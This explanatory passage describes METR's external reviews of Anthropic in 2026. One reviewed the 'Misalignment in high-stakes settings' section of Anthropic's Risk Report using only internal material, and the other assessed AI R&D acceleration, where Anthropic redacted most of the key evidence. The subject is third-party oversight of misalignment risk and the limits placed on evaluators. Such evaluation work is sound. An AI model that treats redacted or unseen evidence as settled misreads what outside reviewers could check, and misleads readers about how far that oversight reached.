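METR does not appear to have published a report from the investigation of Anthropic announced in September 2026. Two other METR publications show how much the terms of access to Anthropic can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced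 broader access for outside evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

METR had much deeper access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions, say whether they depended on redacted material, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.
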